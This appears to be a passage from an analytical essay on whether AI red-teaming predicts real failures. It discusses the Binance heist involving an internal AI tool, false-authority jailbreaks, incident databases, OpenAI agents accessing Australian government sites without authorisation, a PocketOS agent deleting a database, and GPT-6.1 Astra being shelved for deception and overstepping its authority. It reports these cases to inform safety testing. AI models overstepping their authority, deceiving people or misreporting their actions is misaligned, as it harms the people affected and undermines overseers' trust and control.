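The operation took five months. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the thieves had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September, they lured a second engineer into a fake job interview and had him download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach two more engineers' machines. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to drain the exchange's wallets.

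In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal said that the internal tool was the only new element. He described the rest as conventional and said, "None of it required a model". Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls, but his description matches the published timeline.

The published accounts do not make clear whether the thieves tricked the AI tool or used access it already had. A red team could look for the first problem, a failure of the model, by trying to mislead the tool. Finding the second, a failure of permissions, would require asking what an intruder on one employee's laptop could do with the tool. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which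 suggests that permissions were at least part of the problem.

As far as is known, Binance had published no red-team report on the tool, which is unsurprising because companies rarely publish tests of software meant only for their own staff. Even a thorough jailbreak test of the underlying model would not have shown which computers the tool could reach.

### Real attackers and red teams

The attackers in these cases used simpler methods than many red teams do. The spies lied about who they were and relied mostly on freely available security software. Red teams know this kind of lie well. In FAR.AI's tests, falsely claiming special authority worked almost every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So exploit-seeking reports cover some of the methods real attackers use.

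Laboratory jailbreak tests cover the later stages of an attack less well because they usually end when the model gives a forbidden answer. The spies needed many answers that each looked innocent, and the Binance thieves needed a foothold from which to use the AI tool. To reproduce either operation, a red team would have to test a whole sequence of actions on a realistic network and judge the sequence by its result.

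Real attackers can also accept more failures. The spies broke into only a handful of about 30 targets, which was apparently enough to make the campaign worthwhile. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak was 75 percent. Although one figure concerns break-ins and the other concerns answers, they show why a test built to compare models may require a higher success rate than an attacker would.

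All of this comes from three cases, only two of which involved known attackers. Spies and thieves who used more unusual methods may also have been better at avoiding detection.

### How failures get into the records

Two public collections are meant to record AI failures more systematically. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in press articles and publishes AI-generated summaries. The AI Incident Database also gathers press coverage, and its record of the PocketOS case links to several articles about the deletion.

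Counting entries in such collections is a poor way to count failures, because one entry can cover several incidents. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) covers several thefts worth more than $600 million in total, while another entry covers the deletion of one company's database. No published study seems to have counted how often testers had foreseen the incidents. Researchers would need findings dated before each release to do this, and developers keep most of those private.

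Failures also have to become visible before anyone can record them. Grok insulted people on a public social network, ChatGPT's flattery reached a huge audience, and PocketOS's founder wrote a post that spread widely. If the telephone company's help desk gave a customer a stranger's address, the customer might never mention it and the stranger might never find out. Incident records therefore probably undercount small, private failures, which may be the most common kind.

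Companies also choose what to disclose and when. In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without permission, including a portal with private data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials did not learn of this until almost three months later, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. The incident was therefore missing from the public record that summer.

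The Australian case is also hard to classify. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says it happened during internal training and evaluation, so the failure reached the outside world before any release. A study limited to released products would omit it.

Published accounts of attacks are also biased, because a company can report only the attacks it notices. Anthropic, for example, published a report about how it stopped spies it had discovered on its service. Such cases may make monitoring look more effective than it is, and they probably include too many attackers who were careless or conspicuous.

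### Warnings that look clear afterwards

After a failure, it is easy to find someone who had worried about it, so the expert testers' remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off may look like a clearer warning now than it was at the time. To judge how informative it was, we would need to know how often testers said the same about updates that turned out fine.

Suppose that one update in twenty is bad, and that expert testers express unease about 80 percent of bad updates and 30 percent of good ones. When they express unease, the chance that the update is bad is

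(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 12 percent

A developer who blocked every update that made testers uneasy would hold back about seven good updates for each bad one. But someone who later examined only the failures would find that testers had been uneasy about 80 percent of them, and would conclude that the developer had ignored an excellent warning system. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. OpenAI could have responded to the unease with a few more days of testing instead of choosing between launching and cancelling, so the calculation doesn't excuse the launch.

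The first infection at Binance, on a laptop in June, raises the same difficulty. It turned out to be the first step in a $6.3 billion theft. Binance responded to the warning by replacing the laptop and resetting the credentials, but the company says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during the year, and it had no obvious way to know that this infection mattered more than the rest.

Published findings can be read selectively in the same way. A long system card describes many odd behaviours, most of which never cause a known incident. After the PocketOS deletion, the passage about the borrowed access token stands out. A fair test of system cards would count every warning, including those that no known incident followed, and would set in advance how closely an incident must match a warning to count as foreseen.

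### The model that OpenAI did not release

Failures that developers catch and fix in testing seldom appear in incident records, because they never reach users. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authority and one about reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

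These evaluations seem closer to exploratory than to exploit-seeking red teaming, because they tested how the model behaves when given a task. They also examined much the same problem as in the PocketOS case, where an agent went far beyond its task. The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let problems such as deception block a launch.

If the tests were right, the decision prevented some number of deleted files and false reports. None of them will ever appear in a database. This can make good testing look bad. Let d be the share of serious failures that testers find before release, and a the share of those findings that the developer acts on successfully. The share of incidents that testers had foreseen is then

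d(1 − a) / (1 − da)

The table applies this to two invented developers, each with 100 serious failures in its models before testing.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by testers | 90 | 50 |
| Failures fixed or kept from release | 85 | 10 |
| Failures that reach users | 15 | 90 |
| Of those, found by testers beforehand | 5 (33%) | 40 (44%) |

The careful developer's testers find far more problems, but the careless developer's testers would score better in a study of incidents. The same distortion affects comparisons between the two kinds of red teaming. If developers fix exploits promptly but set aside vaguer findings about behaviour, the remaining incidents will more often match the exploratory findings. Exploratory red teaming will then seem to predict failures better, even if both kinds found the same number.

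GPT-6.1 Astra never went into public use, so nobody can compare its test results with how it would have behaved there, and its case is not proof that OpenAI's tests predict real failures either. The public knows about the decision to drop the model only because The Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. Other developers may have dropped models without the public hearing about it.
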